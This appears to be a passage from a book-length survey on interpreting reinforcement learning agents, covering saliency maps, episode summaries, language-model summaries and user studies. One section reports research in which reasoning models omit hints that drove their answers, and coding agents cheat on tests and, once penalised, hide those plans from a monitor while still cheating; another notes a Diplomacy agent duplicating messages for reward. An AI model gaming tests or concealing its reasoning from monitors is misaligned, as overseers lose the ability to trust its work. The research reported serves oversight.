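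The theorem gives some support for saying that agents have beliefs, but only agents that can pursue many goals. It does not cover the corridor agent, which has one goal and can never put down the key. It also shows that the policy contains information about the world, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. The theorem recovers how the environment really works, whereas beliefs can be false. To recover the agent's own model, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent has one and acts almost optimally according to it, which assumes much of what a sceptic would question.

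Older theorems, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, derive beliefs and desires from consistent choices. Richens and colleagues object that such a derivation shows nothing about what the agent has learned, because it may be possible to assign beliefs and desires even to a policy that acts purely at random.

### Does the word "agent" assume the conclusion?

Reinforcement learning researchers call any trained policy an agent, and some people in AI safety object that the word assumes the policy has goals. Researchers were already using the word in 1995, before deep learning, so finding goals or plans in trained networks was not their reason for adopting it. The critics prefer to say "policy" until someone has evidence that the system plans towards a goal it represents internally.

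This is a good objection to treating the name as evidence. A trained policy may be only a collection of reactions, and the CoinRun agent did not even want what its training rewarded. It is a weaker objection to describing policies in terms of goals, because Dennett's test doesn't require a goal inside the network. We are justified in attributing a goal if it predicts behaviour better than rival descriptions of equal length, including in situations where they disagree. The three descriptions of the corridor agent are about equally short, so an episode with the key in cell 7 is a fair test of them. The goal is the better description if the agent goes straight to the key, and the old rule is better if the agent pushes at the left wall.

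The comparison is fair only if it counts what the reader has to work out. In the corridor, anyone can work out the route to a key, so leaving out the planning makes little difference. In Go, finding the moves that lead to a win is most of the skill, and "it wants to win" leaves the reader to find them all. The description is still useful for predicting who will win, but it captures very little of what the program has learned about how to play.

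*Can we learn much by studying the behaviour of RL policies?*, a forum post about inferring preferences from choices, notes that a policy can act as if it maximises some utility without doing so internally. A goal that predicts an agent's behaviour well is therefore an interpretation of that behaviour. Calling it an interpretation of the mechanism requires evidence from inside the network, such as the plans that researchers found and altered in the Sokoban networks.

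## Do heat maps, example episodes and written summaries count as interpretations?

"The agent wants the key" is a claim that a new situation can prove wrong. Several popular methods instead give readers material that they must turn into such a claim themselves: a map of which parts of the screen affect a network, a few clips of the agent, or a paragraph of prose. Some methods leave more of this work to the reader than others.

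### How to make a heat map

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time:

1. Take the current frame, an image of 80 × 80 pixels, and blur it around one point. The blur is strongest at that point and fades with distance.
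2. Run the network on the blurred frame, leaving all earlier frames sharp.
3. Compare the network's scores for each action with its scores on the original frame.
4. Repeat this for every fifth pixel across and down, and colour each point by the size of the change.

The size of the change is

S = ½ Σ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

where uₐ is the score for action a on the original frame, u′ₐ is the score on the blurred frame, and the sum is over the actions. The researchers preferred a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges and colours that were not in the image.

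Suppose an agent sees the corridor as a picture and scores left at 2 and right at 0 when the key is in cell 0. If blurring the key changes the scores to 0 and 2, S is 4. S is also 4 for an agent whose scores change the opposite way, from 0 and 2 to 2 and 0, and for an agent whose scores both rise by 2, even though that agent's choice stays the same.

A heat map's target system therefore consists only of places on a screen, with one number for each. The map shows that something at the left end of the corridor affects the scores. The reader has to supply the word "key", the direction of the effect and what the agent does as a result.

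A heat map can still be informative. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that won over 95% of its games of Pong, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. The heat map showed that the network was sensitive mainly to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball while it lined up the shot. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine that works because the game is predictable.

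The map does not fully support that conclusion. The blur affects only the current frame, and the network has a memory, so the agent may have been relying on where the ball was a moment earlier. Restarting the game with the ball on a different course would be a better test of whether the agent follows a fixed routine.

### Testing what people read into heat maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers for *Exploratory Not Explanatory* and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that relied on heat maps. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was more heat maps from other runs. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

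Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own. They first wrote each claim in the form "if this object is bright on the map, the agent has learned to recognise X and therefore does Y". They then changed the game itself, using versions of two Atari games that let them move objects and edit the score. Moving the ball in Breakout creates an ordinary situation, whereas a blurred ball never occurs in the game, so a network's response to one may reveal little about how it plays.

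One claim was that agents aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel tends to be bright on the heat map. If agents do aim at the tunnel, moving it sideways should move the bright patch with it. Instead, the patch faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Mirroring the ball, paddle and bricks together did not mirror the map either.

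The other two claims were about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the heat map as the player's character, so perhaps the agent used the score to track where it was on its route. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change reduced the agent's reward by a different amount, but the brightness of the score stayed almost the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

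Enemies also seemed to be brighter on the heat map when they were close, as if the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness ranged from −0.298 to 0.119, depending on the enemy. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was between −0.063 and 0.039, which is close to zero.

They concluded that heat maps are a tool for exploring rather than explaining. Their evidence is narrower than that conclusion, since it covers only three claims and one agent in each of two games. In Breakout, they measured how the map changed but not whether the agent still hit the ball towards the tunnel, so the agent may aim at tunnels in some places and not others. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing it hurt the agent's play, but it could not show how the agent used the score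 or how badly a wrong score would affect play.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, objected that Atrey and colleagues still relied on people inspecting maps to form the claims and to check them. They took two automatic tests from research on image classifiers and applied them to five kinds of map, using 1,000 states from each of four games. One test scrambles the network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what those layers learned. The other test starts from a blank or random image and uncovers about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, starting with those the map highlights most. If the map is right, the network's original output should return quickly.

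The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended surprisingly little on the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a score for each action. A map that doesn't depend on this layer can't explain much about why an agent chose left over right. Huber and colleagues also found that a map could be good at showing what makes a situation valuable but worse at showing what makes one action better than another. A user needs to know which of these the colours represent.

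Huber and colleagues tested whether bright pixels affect the network, while Atrey and colleagues tested whether the explanation a person bases on those pixels is true. These are different questions because even a perfectly accurate map can lead a person to a false explanation.

### Choosing which episodes to show

A clip of an agent has an advantage over a heat map, in that everything in it really happened. But an agent may play for thousands of hours, and someone has to choose which few minutes to show. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, automated this choice with a measure of how much a decision matters:

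I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through 50 games and keeps the five states with the largest gap between the returns that the agent expects from its best and worst actions. VIPER uses the same gap to weight mistakes. HIGHLIGHTS shows each state in a 40-step clip, so that the viewer can see what led up to the decision and what followed. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, so that the summary doesn't fill up with five versions of the same event.

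Amir and Amir tested the clips on people, using three Ms. Pac-Man agents of different ability. Forty participants watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of a game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled participants in what should have been the easiest comparison, probably because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more varied clips helped most when the two agents were hardest to tell apart.

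The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison they did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

A summary can leave out a lot of the agent's behavior in the corridor. When γ is 0.9, the five most important states in an episode are cells 4 to 8 with the key, where a wrong step delays a reward that is already close. A summary limited to five single states would show only the agent carrying the key to the door, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that it always goes right. The faulty agent, which goes the wrong way when it is past cell 5 without the key, would produce the same summary if it started in cell 5.

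The measure also relies on the agent's estimates. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent's estimates may not identify the states that people would consider important. This is a serious problem for anyone inspecting an agent for safety. If the agent has not learned that a situation is dangerous, it will estimate similar returns for every action there, and the summary will omit the situation.

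Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, found that a single clip can mislead people even when the agents are good. They used the game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, about twice as many as either of the other two, but people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips struggled to identify it. One clip showed it hopping between logs, and several viewers thought it was indecisive. In a driving task, every clip of one car happened to show it in the bottom lane, the lane another car preferred.

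Their solution was to choose clips to suit the question. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, runs one agent and checks what the other would do in each state. Where their choices differ, it also runs the second agent from that state for a few steps, then ranks the disagreement by the difference in value between the states the two agents reach. People who saw these paired clips were significantly better at identifying the stronger Frogger player. The method can still mislead people or miss differences. In the driving task, it happened to show a careful car driving fast on an empty lane, which made it look careless. In the corridor, it would find the difference between the good and faulty agents only if an episode began past cell 5.

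What a viewer learns also depends on how they generalise. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) note in *SySLLM* that people's understanding of a policy varies greatly with the examples they see. One viewer who sees the corridor agent step left may infer a goal, such as fetching the key, and work out the other moves from that. Another may assume that it also steps left in similar cells. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) simulated both kinds of viewer and found that they reconstructed a policy better when the method of choosing examples matched their way of generalising. The clips are therefore only part of the translation, and the viewer has to supply the rest, a rule for extending them to other situations.

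### Summaries people prefer

A written summary generalises from an agent's episodes so that the reader doesn't have to. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes the published version of SySLLM, which uses a language model to write such a summary. A program first turns each step of an episode into text, such as a description of a locked door with a key to its left, followed by the agent's action. The language model reads 50 of these episodes and writes several candidate summaries. If the text is too long, it summarises the parts and then summarises those summaries. The system represents each candidate's meaning as a list of numbers and picks one at a middling distance from the average, to avoid wording that is too general or too specific.

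In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred these written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Participants also rated the text higher on all eight measures of quality, including how well it helped them understand the agent. But when they had to use a summary to pick out the agent from three short videos, those with text did not do significantly better than those with clips. For one of the three agents, the participants with text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

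A summary that people are willing to read has some value, but their preference for it isn't evidence that it is true. One participant liked the text because it explained why the agent seemed to turn at random corners. But the language model had only a record of what the agent saw and did, so any reason it gave was a guess from behaviour.

Admoni and colleagues also compared the generated summaries with ones that experts wrote after watching a two-minute video of each agent. The researchers split all the summaries into single claims and matched them, giving half marks for a partial match. The generated summaries covered 84% of the experts' claims, and the experts supported 84% of the generated claims. All the experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls" in its path and in the squares beside it.

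This is a reasonable check of whether the text describes visible behaviour, but a weak check of anything beyond that. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, one agent chose every action at random. Its six-point summary mentions a poor understanding of what crafting requires, a failure to learn from past mistakes and, oddly, "predictable behavior". The experts supported 93% of the claims, the highest figure for any agent. Yet the agent has no understanding of crafting at all, and someone who read all six points might never realise that it was choosing at random.

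### Turning the text into rules

Vague text is hard to check because two readers can draw different predictions from it. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the text precise enough for a program to follow. A user asks an agent that adjusts the angle of mobile-phone antennas a question such as "When will you uptilt?" A language model turns the question into a database search, and an ordinary program groups the matching states and fills in a template to produce a statement that the agent does this when interference is below medium, signal strength is low to medium, and so on. The researchers also tried having language models write the answer, but the models dropped some information.

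They then convert the text back into rules. In each state, the rules give the action the agent took most often under the same conditions. If no condition fits, the nearest one is used. This lets them measure how many states the text covers, whether it lists the same condition under different actions, how often its rules match the agent's recorded actions, and how much reward the rules earn when they are used to choose actions in place of the agent.

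The results vary widely by task. For balancing a pole on a cart, the rules matched about 73% of the agent's actions, where guessing between the two possible actions would match about half, but they earned only about 17% of the best score recorded in the experiments. For driving an underpowered car up a hill, a refined version matched 93% and completed the task in some episodes. On the antennas, one set of rules matched 80% of actions and earned 0.505 per step, while a cruder set matched only 70% but earned 0.544, close to the network's 0.554. As with decision trees, the rules that described the agent less accurately worked better as a replacement for it.

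The text conveys slightly less than the rules do, because a reader won't know to fall back on the nearest condition. Even so, this is the clearest case of a written summary that meets the translation definition. Its terms have fixed meanings, its conditions lead to particular actions, and the size of its errors has been measured. However, it reads like a rulebook, and the antenna explanations needed about 20 conditions.

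### Explanations of agents that play Diplomacy

Some reinforcement learning agents are now language models, which produce a lot of text. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied one such agent, which learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. They had 6,400 game records from two training runs and wanted to know how the agent's behaviour changed during training.

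The researchers generated hypotheses in two ways. In the first, language models summarised each game, then each batch of games, and then proposed what had changed. In the second, the researchers fed the game records to a separate language model and used a sparse autoencoder to tag the text with features of that model's activity. They then looked for features that became more or less common during training, and had a language model group related ones. Although the second method uses a tool for looking inside networks, it examines the separate model's network rather than the agent's, so the result is an interpretation of what the agent wrote and did.

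Three developers of the training environment judged whether each hypothesis was worth exploring and whether they could apply it easily to new examples. Language models then had the harder task of identifying which of two short excerpts came from early in training and which came from late, with and without the hypothesis.

| Source of hypotheses | Worth exploring | Easy to apply | Improved predictions significantly |
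|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 (90%) |

The hypotheses that the developers liked best did worst in the test. The test was somewhat unfair to these hypotheses, because they often concerned strategy over a whole game, and a 250-token excerpt (a page or less) may contain no sign of that strategy. A group of features about imperial titles, by contrast, can show up in a single sentence.

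People also found the task difficult in a further study, where 32 participants tried it with 12 of the feature groups and 6 of the language-model hypotheses. Accuracy rose for 7 of the feature groups and 1 of the language-model hypotheses. One hypothesis raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while another, about the use of foreign languages, lowered it by 28 points because several of the excerpts contained no foreign language. These figures are rough, with about 15 responses per hypothesis, but they suggest that a sensible-sounding explanation can leave people less accurate than they would be without one.

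The feature method also revealed two patterns that nobody had been looking for. The agent earned a small reward for each message it sent, and late in training it began to send duplicates. It also began to duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. Yan and colleagues confirmed both patterns by searching the text directly. These findings are modest, but anyone can check them by counting the duplicates.

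### Reading an agent's own reasoning

The Diplomacy agent, like many language-model agents, writes out its thinking before it acts. Reading this text looks like the easiest form of interpretation, because the agent's reasons are already in English. Unlike a SySLLM summary, this text can affect what the agent does next, because the agent reads it as it goes on.

An agent's written explanation may or may not describe what caused its action. Suppose a corridor agent writes "I have no key, so I will go left" and then goes left. The sentence may have led to the step, or the network may have already selected left and then produced a sentence to match. The agent may also be responding to a lamp that lights up when it picks up the key, which the sentence leaves out. A researcher could change "no key" to "the key" in the text and see whether the agent turns right, then switch the lamp on by hand and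 see whether the text mentions the lamp.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran tests like the one with the lamp in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

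The text is still useful when the agent does write down its plans. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained agents on programming tasks and found that the agents often wrote openly about cheating on the tests. A monitor given this reasoning caught more cheating than one given only the agents' actions. But when the researchers penalised agents for writing such plans, the agents learned to leave them out and continued to cheat.

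Written reasoning is easiest to trust when a task is too hard to do without it. If an agent can't multiply two long numbers without writing out the steps, the steps must include some of the calculation. This argument is getting weaker for some tasks, because measurements published by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in December 2025 show that newer models can solve more problems without writing anything down.

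Written reasoning is therefore better treated as part of the agent's behaviour, and sometimes part of its mechanism, than as a finished interpretation. In the Diplomacy study, one feature group that distinguished early from late training was made up of moments when the agent broke off with "Wait" and corrected itself. This shows that the agent's writing changed, but testing whether it also caught more of its own mistakes would require comparing its moves with and without the corrections.

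### Completing the translation

Under the translation definition, heat maps, clips and summaries usually have a source and a reader, but they tend to lack a statement of what carries over from the agent. Without that statement, nobody can tell when the account is wrong.

Often a sentence or two would turn these outputs into interpretations. A heat map of the corridor with a bright patch over the key becomes an interpretation once someone adds that the agent goes left while the key is in cell 0 and right once the key is gone. Removing the key from the picture would test this. A set of clips needs a rule for the states it does not show, and the range of states over which the rule should hold. A written summary needs to be precise enough for two readers to predict the same action, and it needs a list of known exceptions. An agent's own written reasoning needs evidence that changing the text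 changes the action.

These additions may turn out to be false, as they did for the tunnel in Breakout. They may make an account longer or less pleasant to read, but they can also make it much shorter. Instead of six points, a summary of the random Crafter agent would only need to say that the agent chooses each action with equal probability, whatever it sees.

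## How can we tell whether an interpretation has succeeded?

Researchers can test an interpretation once it is precise enough to be wrong, but they first have to decide what it was meant to achieve. The rule "Go left without the key and right with it" could be meant as a copy of the corridor agent, a replacement for it, an account of its network or a way to help people predict it. Each aim needs a different test, and passing one test is weak evidence that the interpretation would pass the others.

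### Five definitions and their tests

The table lists five definitions of success, each with the measure it requires. The last column gives a case that does well on that row's measure and badly on the other four.

| Success means | Measure | A case that passes only this measure |
|---|---|---|
| A compact copy | Fidelity on the agent's own states, for a description under a stated length | A small tree that tests hidden state codes. It matches 13 of the best corridor agent's 14 moves but turns back in cell 5 with the key |
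| A readable replacement | Return when the description chooses the actions | The two-line rule, as a description of an agent that always goes right |
| The true mechanism | Whether changing the network's internal activity changes the action as predicted | "Changing this unit changes the move in cell 5", which is true but leaves out the rest of the network |
| The correct goal | Whether the agent still pursues the stated outcome when the situation changes | "It wants to win", as a description of a strong Go program |
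| Human understanding | How much better people predict the agent with the description than without it | "It likes the right-hand wall", as a description of the best corridor agent |

The tree in the first row would never open the door. It also doesn't specify a goal, and people watching the corridor couldn't use it because they can't see the codes. The two-line rule earns the highest possible return, but an agent that always goes right never fetches the key, so the rule wrongly predicts every move that agent makes.

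The last row shows that helping people predict an agent's moves can be a weak test of an interpretation. Someone who believes that the agent likes the right-hand wall will predict a step right every time. That is correct for 9 of the 14 moves in an episode, or 64%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The description improves people's predictions even though it is wrong about the goal and the mechanism, and an agent that followed it would never get the key.

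A good description can pass several of these tests. The two-line rule perfectly copies the one-unit network that computes 2k − 1, could replace it, and correctly describes how it works. Researchers can't assume that a description of a larger network will do all three. A surrogate's return measures how well the surrogate performs the task, so a paper that reports only that return hasn't tested whether it has explained the agent's reasoning.

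### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers also have to decide whether to test an interpretation on people and, if so, on which people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation often relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They set out three levels of evaluation that differ in cost and in how closely they resemble real use.

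At the most convincing and most expensive level of evaluation, experts perform a real task. If a decision tree is supposed to help safety inspectors find faults in a driving agent, the test is whether they find more faults with the tree than without it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the explanation with ones written by people. The study in which four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero came close to this level, but the grandmasters solved chosen positions, which is simpler than playing a game.

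The middle level uses simpler tasks, so researchers can recruit ordinary volunteers. In *forward simulation*, people read an explanation and predict what the model will do with a given input, such as which way the corridor agent will move in cell 3 without the key. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see what the model did and work out what would have to change for it to do something else. If the agent stepped left in cell 5, a good answer is that it would need to have the key. People can also choose the better of two explanations, but the one they prefer may not help them more. In the SySLLM study, most participants preferred written summaries to clips but were not significantly better at recognising the agent with them.

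The least demanding level of evaluation relies on a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of nodes in a tree, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy works. Researchers who call a policy interpretable simply because it is a tree skip that step. Kohler and colleagues' measures of program size and running time have better support, because their results broadly agree with earlier studies of people.

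Results at one level should guide the choice of tests at the others. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a real task in each row and a method in each column. One cell might record how well a decision tree with a depth below four helped doctors identify pneumonia. Patterns in the table would show which methods suit which tasks, and which proxies predict success in real use. But filling each cell takes an experiment in a real application.

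### What is the understanding for?

Some researchers in AI safety judge an interpretation by what it helps a person do. They expect someone who understands an agent to be better able to predict what it will do in a new situation, check that it has a certain property, find a fault in it or improve it. They don't count a feeling of understanding as success if it helps with none of these. Persuasion is a more suspect purpose, because a method can convince people that an agent is safe whether or not it is. For example, a heat map could look just as reassuring after someone scrambled the network's weights.

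A demanding test of prediction is to ask people to design a situation that produces a particular behaviour, without letting them run the agent. The faulty corridor agent goes the wrong way past cell 5 when it doesn't have the key, so someone who understands it could make it fail by starting it in cell 7 without the key. Someone who had learned only the two-line rule would not know to do this.

This view also requires a person to be involved. A better training algorithm improves agents but isn't an interpretation, because nobody has to understand anything. A program that proves facts about a policy is closer to an interpretation, because a person has to decide which facts are worth proving.

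The standard is harder to apply to basic science. Doshi-Velez and Kim include scientific understanding among the reasons for wanting explanations, and point out that nobody can fully state what knowledge is. A discovery about how agents plan may have no practical use for years. It should still let someone predict the result of an experiment, as researchers did when they altered a Sokoban agent's plan and the agent carried out the new one. Prediction is therefore a reasonable minimum for most interpretations, and most studies with people test for it.

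### Describing an agent and predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested both whether people could describe an agent and whether they could predict its actions. The 124 participants had no training in AI, and most had played strategy games. The agent played a simple war game. At each of 14 decision points, it had to attack one of four quarters of the map, and participants predicted which one it would choose.

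After each prediction, participants saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing more. Another group also saw heat maps, another saw reward bars, and the last saw both. Reward bars divide the return that the agent expects from an action into parts:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where each c is a type of reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or a penalty for damaging a friendly one. Participants saw each explanation only after they had made their prediction, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new one.

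At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas. The group given both kinds of explanation scored higher than the group given neither (p = 0.005, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 200 experiments).

No group got better at predicting the agent's actions during the session. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group did better than guessing. At three decision points, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with neither had the highest. Some people given both explanations tried to take everything into account, while people given neither used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both also ran out of time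 on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The people who described the agent best were therefore sometimes the worst at predicting its behavior. Either half of the experiment alone would have given a misleading impression of the explanations.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, also noticed that the agent predicted penalties for hitting its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned these estimates while it was still choosing some actions at random, and they remained after the random choices stopped. The participants had learned something true about what the network computes, but testing whether they could predict the agent's next move might not reveal it.

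### Confidence without accuracy

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend evaluating an explanation by measuring what people can do with it, and compare several ways of doing so. Researchers often ask people how well they understand an explanation or how much they like it, but Gyevnar and Towers argue that the answers reveal people's opinions and not whether the explanation helped them.

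Researchers can test an interpretation by asking people to predict the agent's next action. The answers are easy to check, but they may also be easy to guess, and they reveal little about a task that takes thousands of actions. Asking for the agent's overall goal tests broader understanding, but researchers have to train several agents with different rewards. Asking for its next sub-goal would be useful in long tasks, but there is no agreed definition of a sub-goal. Researchers can also ask how the situation would have to differ for the agent to act differently, or record how long people take to answer, though times vary a lot for other reasons. When people and agents work as a team, the team's score and how often its members get in each other's way are also useful measures.

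The choice of test limits which explanations researchers can fairly compare. For example, if an explanation states the agent's next action, people asked to predict that action can copy the answer. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition with no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing. They recommend asking about confidence only as a supplement, because a person who is confident and wrong may be worse off than one who has seen no explanation.

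Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) applied the goal test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose lives as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw game situations with an explanation of the agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Participants answered four questions for each kind of explanation, then rated their own understanding from 1 to 5.

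| Explanation | Correct goal | Average self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and only people who saw the video did clearly better than that for every goal. The forecast helped people mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose lives, because only that agent's rewards were negative. For the other three goals, people with the forecast were right about 30% of the time. With the heat map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

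People rated their understanding of the sentence almost as highly as their understanding of the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. When people felt very confident about an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time. The forecast had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. A researcher who relied on the ratings would have ranked these explanations incorrectly.

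The comparison favours explanations of future behaviour, since a heat map or a sentence about one action wasn't designed to reveal a long-term goal. Some participants also found the instructions or the explanations confusing, and there were only four questions per explanation. These problems may account for some of the low scores, but they don't explain why people were so confident.

### One method, three scores

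Most papers that present a method report one or two kinds of evidence. *ReShap* reports three, scoring its surrogates by return, by agreement with the agent and in a study with people. It records what a trained agent does over 1,000 episodes, then fits a decision tree and two kinds of formula to that data. For Atari games, a neural network first reduces each picture to 16 numbers.

Return and agreement can rank the surrogates differently. In a lunar-landing game, the tree copied from one agent chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states but earned 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which uses weighted sums to give each action a probability, agreed with the agent in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the agent's return. *ReShap* treats return as the main measure, which suits someone who wants a new controller but not someone who wants to understand the original agent.

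In the user study, 50 participants answered four questions about a Ms. Pac-Man tree and then said how much they trusted it. The questions were about the tree, not the agent, so even perfect answers would show only that people could follow the tree.

The questions also required no understanding of the game. One gave feature 2 as 6909.615, feature 4 as 2007.798 and feature 12 as 15111.683, with no stated meaning for any of them. *ReShap* acknowledges this lack of meaning as a limitation.

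It is also unclear whether all three scores concern the same tree. The researchers used the full tree to measure return and agreement, but the printed version stops after three tests. It begins by testing feature 13, which doesn't appear in the four questions. To show that one description is faithful, effective and readable, researchers would need to score the same tree on all three.

### Changing the game to test an explanation

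Studies with people are slow, costly and fairly rare. Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and colleagues, which found that only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included one. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) replace people with a language model and use the agent itself to check the model's answers.

Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, uses three agents that play the survival game Crafter. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios consists of an agent, a situation and a question, such as why the agent is making a pickaxe instead of a sword. A system writes an answer in English, and the benchmark scores it in three steps:

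1. An evaluating language model reads the situation, the question and the explanation. It writes five predictions, each giving a change to the situation and the action that the agent should then take if the explanation is right.
2. A program makes each change and runs the agent.
3. The score is the share of the five predictions that match what the agent does.

For the corridor, the explanation might be "it stepped left in cell 5 because it always fetches the key first". The evaluator could predict that the agent would also step left from cell 7 when it doesn't have the key. The faulty agent would step right, so the explanation would lose a point.

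Explanations from language models usually did badly on this test. A model with no tools for examining the agent scored 0.14, and one that used several standard explanation tools scored 0.17. Yet a language model rated both systems' explanations 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and almost as high for relevance.

Kim and colleagues' own system, FAX, breaks a draft explanation into separate claims, tests them by changing the situation and running the agent, and removes those that fail. It scored 0.46, but only 0.18 when they replaced these tests with an instruction to reflect on the draft. The improvement therefore seems to come from running the agent, although they did not try giving another system the same number of extra runs without directing them at particular claims.

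A score of 0.46 reflects the accuracy of predictions that the evaluator bases on the explanation, not the share of the explanation's statements that are true. The test therefore differs for each explanation, and it may be easier for one that makes a few modest claims than for one that describes a whole strategy. FAX also generates its explanations using the same kind of experiment that the benchmark uses to score them. If an explanation reports what happens when the iron is removed, the evaluator may propose the same change. In a related test on tables of data, Kim and colleagues gave less credit for predictions that copied a change from the explanation.

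The paper also acknowledges that it did not check whether people can use the explanations. Testing the explanations on a fixed set of altered situations and with a group of human readers would make the results easier to interpret. Even without these tests, the benchmark shows that how well an explanation is written is no evidence that it is true of the agent.

### Can a language model stand in for a human reader?

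A language model can answer thousands of test questions for less than the cost of a small study with people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures how much more accurately one model predicts another's behavior when given an explanation. It uses this improvement to approximate how useful the explanation is to people, citing earlier evidence that the two are positively correlated.

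Language models may also be less swayed by good writing than people are, at least when making predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting evidence as more fluent text improved a language-model reader's accuracy only very slightly, and that the information in the text mattered more.

The main problem with using a language model to test an explanation is that the model may predict the output well without it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's profession from a short biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was right in half of them and wrong in the other half, which means a language model that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 with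 no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have matched at least 40% of its mistakes.

Explanations usually added little to these scores, even when they differed greatly in quality. For one group of professions, readers scored 0.712 with explanations from either of two methods, although one method described the classifier's dentist category with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" and the other used words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth".

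One solution is to hide the names of the categories, so the reader has to predict "Class 0" instead of "surgeon". Poché and colleagues found that this favors explanations that reveal the names. An explanation that only linked Class 0 to the word "surgeon" beat every real method, though it contained no information about how the classifier works.

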